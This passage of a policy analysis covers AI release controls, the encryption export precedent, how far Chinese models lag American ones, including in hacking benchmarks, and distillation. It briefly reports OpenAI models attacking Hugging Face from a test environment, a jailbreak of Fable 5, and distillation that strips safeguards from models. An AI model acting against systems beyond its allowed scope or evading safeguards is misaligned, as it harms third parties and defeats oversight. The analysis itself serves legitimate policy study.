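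In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with it, and existing tools already automated much of the search. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Mythos has made the assumption about balance doubtful. A release control can undermine the assumption about access if it takes the best model away from defenders, as the June order did.

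The same method can assess a hosted American model when an open-weight rival such as K3 is already available. The marginal risk of Fable 5 then comes only from capabilities that K3 lacks and that attackers can use despite Anthropic's safeguards. A somewhat stronger model with good classifiers might add very little risk. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, so the classifiers need testing too.

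If no equally good substitute is freely available yet, releasing a model adds harm only until one is. Suppose the release would add *h* units of harm per day and the substitute will arrive in *L* days. Immediate release then adds *hL* units in total, and a review that delays release by *d* days avoids *h* × min(*d*, *L*) of them. Marginal risk can therefore be used to estimate how much harm a control prevents, while foreign availability is a yes-or-no test. The estimate depends on *h*, which nobody has measured well.

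People also disagree about what to compare a model with. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in June Sacks described the jailbreak of Fable 5 as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, which is an argument about marginal risk, while Sacks was describing the danger in absolute terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, and proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's skill, money, organisation and time in advance. These details matter because K3 may be a good substitute for a restricted model if the attacker is a criminal group with a rack of servers, but a poor one if the attacker is a teenager with a laptop.

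A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken an open model's protections further, so the harm may exceed what the first test suggested. Marginal risk can also mislead if every developer relies on it. Each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available and correctly describe the step as small. After ten such steps, the public might have a capability that no government would have approved in a single release.

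### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of encryption products, though foreigners could already buy them elsewhere. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, which protects bank transfers but also hides messages from intelligence agencies. Export rules treated most encryption products as munitions until late 1996, when President Clinton moved the commercial ones to the Commerce Department's export control list, with special restrictions (Federal Register, 1996).

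The restrictions depended partly on key length. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. For a time the government also pressed for key recovery, a feature that lets an authorised third party obtain the key.

WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* describes comparable foreign encryption products as readily available from countries with weaker rules. According to Reed Smith (2000), American software companies complained that they were uncompetitive because the government restricted even relatively weak encryption that foreigners could easily get. The rules also did not stop people from importing foreign encryption into the United States, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes.

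The encryption export controls would probably have failed a foreign availability test, but President Clinton exempted them. The Export Administration Act generally barred the president from controlling goods that were freely available abroad in sufficient quantity and comparable quality. In Executive Order 13026, Clinton determined that exporting encryption could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. He added that the government could not discuss the availability of those products in public or in court without revealing classified information. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations still excludes those encryption items from the test.

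A marginal-risk test of the encryption export controls would have given a less clear result. A foreign army or a careful criminal could obtain strong encryption without American help, so American exports added little to what they could do. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Even though better products were on sale, exporting popular American programs with weak encryption probably kept a good deal of ordinary traffic easier to read, which may have been useful to intelligence agencies.

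The US government loosened its encryption export controls in stages. According to *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report, the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products in 1998 and backed away from key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put the change into effect in January 2000.

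Foreign competition and the growth of internet commerce were two reasons for the retreat. Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, but it was divided. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) records that the House armed services and intelligence committees wrote much more restrictive versions of one bill. The government relaxed the rules again later in 2000, after its head of encryption controls had said it would do so if the European Union did.

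The government kept some release controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required companies to report after export, and required licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces. The attempt to keep strong encryption from the rest of the world had failed because of foreign competition, but officials could still find out what American companies were selling.

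This history is fair evidence against a long unilateral ban on AI releases, but weaker evidence against a short review. Foreign encryption was already on sale while the controls were in force, so *L* was effectively zero, whereas an AI follower may take months to arrive. Strong encryption also stays good enough for years, while AI models keep improving, and each new dangerous capability starts its own period in which a delay might help.

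Encryption differs from AI in who can make it, what it does and how it is supplied. A small team can write a good encryption program, while training a frontier model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, which leaves far fewer suppliers who could undercut a control. Encryption mainly protects its users, and restricting it left honest people less secure. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters more who gets it first. American companies sold encryption as copies that customers kept, whereas the developer of a hosted AI model can change it for every user after a review.

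### Three imaginary followers

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that harm depends on who can use a capability, not on whose model supplies it. Three hypothetical Chinese developers illustrate what follows from this.

If a Chinese developer matched the best American model on the day the American model finished training, but never let outsiders use its own, the development lag would be zero, yet a criminal who couldn't get the American model would have no substitute. A release control could then prevent public misuse for as long as it lasted, and even the modest conclusion would be wrong. The Chinese state might still use the Chinese model for espionage, but releasing the American model wouldn't prevent that either. If Beijing decides to keep its most capable models inside China, the real situation will be somewhat closer to this case.

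If the Chinese developer publishes its weights the day after the American model is ready, a review of any length delays the capability by only one day, which gives defenders almost no extra time. The government would still learn about the American model, and the model's safeguards could still improve, but officials would have to justify the hold on those grounds alone. Whether the Chinese developer offers hosted access first also matters, because a host can still refuse requests. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

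Finally, a developer might always stay exactly one year behind the American leader and publish every model. If the leader reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability on January 1, 2026, the follower reaches it on January 1, 2027, and anyone can then download a model with that ability. The leader has kept improving and is still a year ahead, but its lead no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

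In a second world, the leader reaches the dangerous level only in January 2028, and the follower is three months behind. The lead is a quarter as long, yet the public gets the dangerous capability in April 2028, 15 months later than in the first world. If the leader reaches the level at date *T*, the follower reaches it at *T* + *L*, so the same lag can put the follower's arrival next month or years away, depending on *T*. Once the follower has arrived, reviewing the leader's newer models can't delay public access to that capability, though it may still catch new dangers.

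The size of the lead matters more in direct contests, such as those between two armies or between a defender with a newer model and an attacker with an older one. Even there, export controls have limits. Just Security argued that they may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### Risks before release

Release controls concern models that people outside the developer might use. Toh and Jain distinguish who may obtain a capability from how capable a system may become, and a release control governs only who may obtain it. A model used only internally can still cause harm if spies steal its weights, employees misuse it, or it acts against instructions. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 started from a test environment, so a rule about which customers may use a model would not have stopped them.

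A hold may even increase these risks a little. During the hold, the developer has a model that is more valuable to thieves than any on the market, and it can keep using that model to write code and build its successor. The security measures in the August framework address part of this problem, but only for models that a developer plans to release.

Export law can restrict employees' access to a model's weights, but only crudely. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would affect employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers the company needs to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, but many of them are citizens or permanent residents, so the control would exclude a smaller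 share. An American employee who planned to steal the weights would keep full access.

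## How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026, the US government's testers estimated that China was about eight months behind. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Chinese developers made progress in between, but much of the difference between the estimates comes from what people measured.

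### What a lag measures

Nobody can know the lag for a new level of capability until a Chinese model reaches it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes two gaps that analysts can consider in the meantime. The backward-looking gap is how long ago an American model first passed the best Chinese model's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the best American model's current level.

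Nearly all published figures are for the backward-looking gap, because it can be calculated from past results, while the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. But a government deciding whether to hold back a new model needs the forecast, because it wants to know when a substitute will appear. The *L* in the earlier arithmetic is therefore a forward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking gap is probably longer if the leader has just made a large jump.

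A backward-looking gap also goes out of date quickly. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) describes it as the time within which the Chinese model reached a level previously associated with a closed American one. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on October 23. If the 93 days end on that date, the matching American model was more than four months old when the figure appeared in December. The gap grows by a day every day until the next Chinese flagship comes out, and then it drops, so measuring it on the launch day of a strong Chinese model gives an unusually small number.

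The estimated lag can change by months depending on which release dates are compared. Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), 11 days after hosted access began. It promised K3.1 Pro's weights for November 4, twelve days after launch, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot had published them by late November. The weights' release date is the relevant one if the worry is a model that nobody can monitor or recall.

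The American dates are further apart. Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Outside partners got the model on April 7, and the public got Fable 5, which is about as capable, on June 9. The June date gives the public lag, which is three and a half months shorter than a lag measured from February. The February date is closer to the one needed for the development lag, but calculating that lag also requires knowing when Chinese developers finish their models, which they don't disclose. scaling01 suspects that the development lag is longer than the public one, since American companies test for longer and were holding back their best models.

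The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found that from 2023 onward, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two comparisons group models differently, since some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They also cover different periods, so the averages do not show that the lag fell from seven months to four.

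### Two answers from the same scores

Many reports give the gap in points or percentages, and converting it to months requires an assumption about the speed of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

Epoch AI's index places models on a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, then finds the capability score for each model that best predicts all its results. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because most benchmarks stop being informative within one to three years, according to Epoch. Epoch also reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

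Kimi K2.6 was the best Chinese model in Epoch's listing up to May 2026, with 151.6 points. K3 is stronger, with an unofficial score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated using early results from Epoch and Moonshot. K3.1 Pro would probably score higher, but it apparently has no rating on this index yet, so 155.5 is the highest Chinese score available.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. K3 is 18.5 points lower, a gap of almost 16 months at 14 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, 2026, scored 155.9, so the frontier passed K3's level only nine months before Fable 5.2 appeared.

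The two answers differ because the frontier had sped up. It rose by about 18 points from February to November, a rate of 24 points a year, so dividing the gap by the older, slower rate overstates how long American developers took to cover it. The two methods had agreed in April, before the jump. K2.6 was then about six points behind the best model on general sale, or five months at the usual rate, and an American model had passed K2.6's level five months earlier.

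Matching K3 to an older model is the safer method, but it is still imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. American models reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so K3's lag at launch could have been three to seven months. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.7 between two versions of Epoch's data, which is equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the usual rate.

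Mythos Preview is the natural benchmark for forecasting when Chinese models will catch up, because it is the model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. It has no official score on Epoch's index, but Anthropic published a score on its own version of the index, which scaling01 converted to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. That is plausible, because Fable 5 has an official score of 160. scaling01 then extended the Chinese trend line and forecast that a Chinese model would reach 161 around March 7, 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That would be a little over a year after Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview, eleven months after partners got it, and nine months after the public got Fable 5. A trend line for Moonshot alone reaches 161 earlier, on December 23, 2026. These forecasts date from July and don't account for K3.1 Pro.

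### CAISI's estimates of general capability

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. If students sit different exams, a simple average is unfair to those who got the hard questions. The technique therefore estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. In CAISI's version, the models are the students, and model *i* solves task *j* with probability

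*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI estimated the gap in months by plotting the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a straight line to each group. The American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

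DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. On six of CAISI's nine tests, including all three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which were abstract puzzles, hacking challenges and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language.

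CAISI's tests seem better for measuring the gap. A competition on which every leading model scores above 90% can't show much of a lead even if there is one. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so for private ones. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly.

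Its method is still open to criticism. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust an agency of a government that competes with China. Giving the five areas equal weight is a judgment, and giving more weight to mathematics would have shortened the lag. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch's allows benchmarks to differ in this. All models worked with the same basic software for using tools, although some might do better with a setup designed for them. For example, CAISI later found that another Chinese model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt recommended by its developer.

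That model was GLM-5.2, released with open weights on June 16, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That implies a lag of about six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

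The general lag appears to have shrunk from eight months to six between April and June, but some of that progress probably comes from the change of tests. The test results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning, an area in which DeepSeek had done badly. On most of the tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 scored only one or two points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on PortBench it scored two points lower. Its lead was larger in hacking, at seven points on one set of challenges.

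Chinese models' performance was already uneven in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved only 56% of a set of real software problems, compared with 67% for Opus 4, which was then almost six months old.

### Hacking

For release controls, the lag in hacking matters more than the lag in general ability, since hacking is what the American order of June 2 covers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most careful estimate. The UK institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

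The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks testing individual skills, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well overall as a model from five months earlier.

The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model must attack on its own from start to finish. In one, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has only a few such networks and can't always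 tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five months behind on short hacking tasks, at least seven months behind on long attacks, and eight months behind on CAISI's general measure.

The Chinese models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in an attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

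AISI warned against using its result to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two April 2026 models that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Kimi K3 was the first real test of how far Chinese developers were behind those models.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model gets a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't have access to. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

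K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

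The testers did not convert these results into months, but a rough estimate is possible. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to a model from February. It did worse than GPT-5.5, which came out on April 23 and had scored 41% in CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench. The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the later one. But K3's hacking ability seems to fall between that of American models from February and late April, which puts its backward-looking lag at three to five months.

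A lag of three to five months is consistent with a score of 0 out of 41 against 20 out of 41, because the American models had improved so much since April that a model only a few months behind lacked the ability that mattered most. The lag measures past progress, so it doesn't show how long Chinese developers will take to make the same improvement. It is therefore a poor guide to how long defenders have before an open model can turn a browser flaw into full control of a computer.

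K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. A patient attacker may need only one success, although each failure on a real network could alert the defenders, and the simulation has no penalty for that. The testers had also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which customers get with those safeguards on. K3 did not refuse the exploit work it was asked to do. It may therefore be more useful than the American models to an attacker without a jailbreak, even though it is less capable at hacking.

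### Why a gap of 2.7% is not a time

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and it corresponds to 39 rating points. Such ratings work as in chess, where the difference between two players predicts how often each will win:

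probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A lead of 39 points means people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a modest lead, but describing it as 2.7% of a rating of about 1,450 is misleading, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would win as often as before, but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

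The percentage also doesn't measure how many months behind Chinese models are. Calculating that would require knowing when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current rating. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two good answers is better, and their votes on two decent emails don't show which model could break into a network.

Percentage gaps on ordinary benchmarks have a proper zero, but they don't measure how many months behind Chinese models are. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, again a record low. Such gaps can shrink simply because the leading models are approaching full marks, where the benchmarks can no longer measure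 their lead.

### Whether China caught up in July

The argument that China had caught up was based mainly on coding and office work. In a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. The Decoder notes that no Chinese model had led that ranking before. In a broader ranking of text answers, K3 tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Fable 5 had been on the market for only 37 days and Sol for seven.

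Moonshot itself was more restrained, saying that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026) but trailed both Fable 5 and Sol overall. In the company's own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 objected that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either images or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and that none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. The same analysis measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The model, the date and the method were the same, so the choice of tests alone made the lag more than three times as long.

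The gap is largest in hard mathematics. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. In the FrontierMath results available when K3 launched, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Some observers thought that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 was brittle in a way that suggested such tuning. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it performed in practice about as expected for a model of its size, and noted that its unofficial Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. But tuning can't fully explain K3's results, because Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind only Fable 5, on a private test of long office tasks that Moonshot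 could not have trained on directly.

K3 had therefore caught up or nearly caught up in some kinds of work that many customers pay for. It still lagged in mathematics and hacking, so its coding scores don't show that the June restrictions were futile.

### The gap in the autumn

For two months after K3, Chinese developers released little that attracted attention, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Most of the new Chinese models since late July had been fast, cheap versions.

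K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap on October 23. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model came fourth on the firm's index with 55 points, and Franzen notes that it beat OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis calculated that the gap between the best open and closed models would fall from 12 points to three once Moonshot published the weights. On a test of command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

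The three-point gap soon widened. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. By December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes. In six weeks the gap had almost closed and then returned to about its former size, so a comparison from a single week could make China look level with the United States or as if it were falling behind.

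On November 27, Ahmed said Chinese models might be up to nine months behind and linked the lag to export controls, China's chips and a crackdown on distillation. K3 was also nine months behind Fable 5.2 by the matching method, but K3.1 Pro had come out by the time of Ahmed's claim and should have narrowed the gap. Ahmed's figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the lag in general ability in November.

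A test of engineering judgment by the data company Surge AI also suggests a wide gap. In its 60 tasks, a coding model must choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not be released. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so the test separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else, including their largest American competitor.

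It is hard to tell from six weeks of results whether the lag is growing in the long run. The best American models clearly improved faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, which lengthens the forward-looking gap unless Chinese developers speed up too. K3.1 Pro is evidence that their models were still improving quickly in October.

### The estimates compared

The table lists the main estimates in months. An asterisk means the figure is the number of months between the release dates of two models that the source matched.

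| Source | Comparison | Test | Date of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | around the end of 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | mid-2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Nine benchmarks in five areas | May 2026 | 8 |
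| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | General ability | July 2026 | 6* |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4* |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Epoch Capabilities Index, unofficial score | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
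| scaling01 | Forecast for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview | Epoch Capabilities Index, unofficial score | July 2026 | 11, from 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Chinese open-weight and US models | Several benchmarks | 2026 | 4 |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and a closed US model | Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and competitors | General ability | November 2026 | up to 9 |

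The four-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from a Mozilla report and agrees with Epoch's average for open models. The shortest lag in the table is 1.2 months, or about 37 days, so a 30-day review would fit within it with only about a week left.

In everyday coding and office work, the best Chinese model was between a few weeks and three months behind when it came out. After the American releases in November, a reasonable estimate of the gap in early December is three to five months.

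Chinese models seem to be about five to nine months behind in general ability. The lag is closer to five months if K3.1 Pro improved on K3 enough to keep pace with the frontier, and closer to nine if it didn't. In research-level mathematics, the lag was at least seven months in July and may well be longer now.

On routine hacking tasks, Chinese models released in mid-2026 were three to seven months behind. The lag in writing complete, working exploits is still uncertain. Anthropic gave partners a model with that ability on April 7, and K3 still lacked it in July. If K3.1 Pro has it, the lag was about six and a half months. If not, the lag had already reached eight months by early December, and extending the trend lines from July would put it closer to a year. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as strong in software security, so the lower figure is possible, but confirming it would require repeating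 the joint British and American test.

There is no comparable estimate for biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered far more of them than American models did. But the test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct.

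## How capabilities pass from one developer to another

A developer can catch up with the leader by making the same discoveries itself, learning from publications and new recruits, or waiting for training to get cheaper. It can also imitate the leader's model, buy training material, obtain restricted chips or steal the model's weights. Most successful developers probably combine several of these, so it is hard to tell how much each has helped keep the lag to a few months.

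### Independent work, publications and staff

With enough chips, data and skilled researchers, a developer can reach a capability without help from the leader. Moonshot says it built K3 this way. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, credited K3's new architecture. The model contains 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and activates only 16 at a time, which saves computation. Moonshot estimates that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2's. Huang also described a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It supposedly gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens of text as older methods do out of 40 trillion, which would halve the cost of training.

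These are Moonshot's own figures, but the improvement Moonshot claims is close to the normal pace for the field. K2 came out a year before K3, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms and data make training about 2.8 times as efficient every year across the field.

American developers now publish little about their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, noted that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that leading developers' methods therefore spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Moonshot is more open. It published a report on one of K3's main techniques four months before releasing the model, and American rivals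 could read it.

Engineers who change jobs take what they know to their new employer. Developers try to prevent this with secrecy, and export law can bar some foreign employees from sensitive work. Release controls don't prevent it, because engineers also know about models that their old employer never released.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. American companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

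#### What the student learns

The teacher's final answers show the student what a good result looks like. A record of the teacher's reasoning is more useful because it also contains the steps that lead to the answer. Most of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused were trying to collect such records. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, or write thousands of new problems for the student to practise on.

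A model distilled from a frontier model may gain skills that the prompts did not cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that such a model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. It gives no figures for the size of the effect.

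Training a student model on a teacher model's answers does not copy the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the servers of the teacher's developer, and if the training data consists of helpful answers, it contains few refusals for the student to learn from.

The student also learns only from a sample of what the teacher can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks the training data barely covered. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They were far weaker than K3, so Anthropic's finding is probably a better guide to 2026, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

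Distillation also produces a strong model only if the model being trained is already strong. According to 李, Dean Ball, who by July worked for OpenAI and was criticising K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

K3 was nearly level with American models in coding and office work but well behind in research mathematics and exploit writing. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, so distillation could explain part of that pattern. But a company that worked hardest on what customers pay for would get similar results.

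#### The accusations

In February 2026, three American developers publicly reported attempts to distill their models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" in a February 12 memo to a House committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail, reporting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

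In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Its figures in September were higher still:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
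| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
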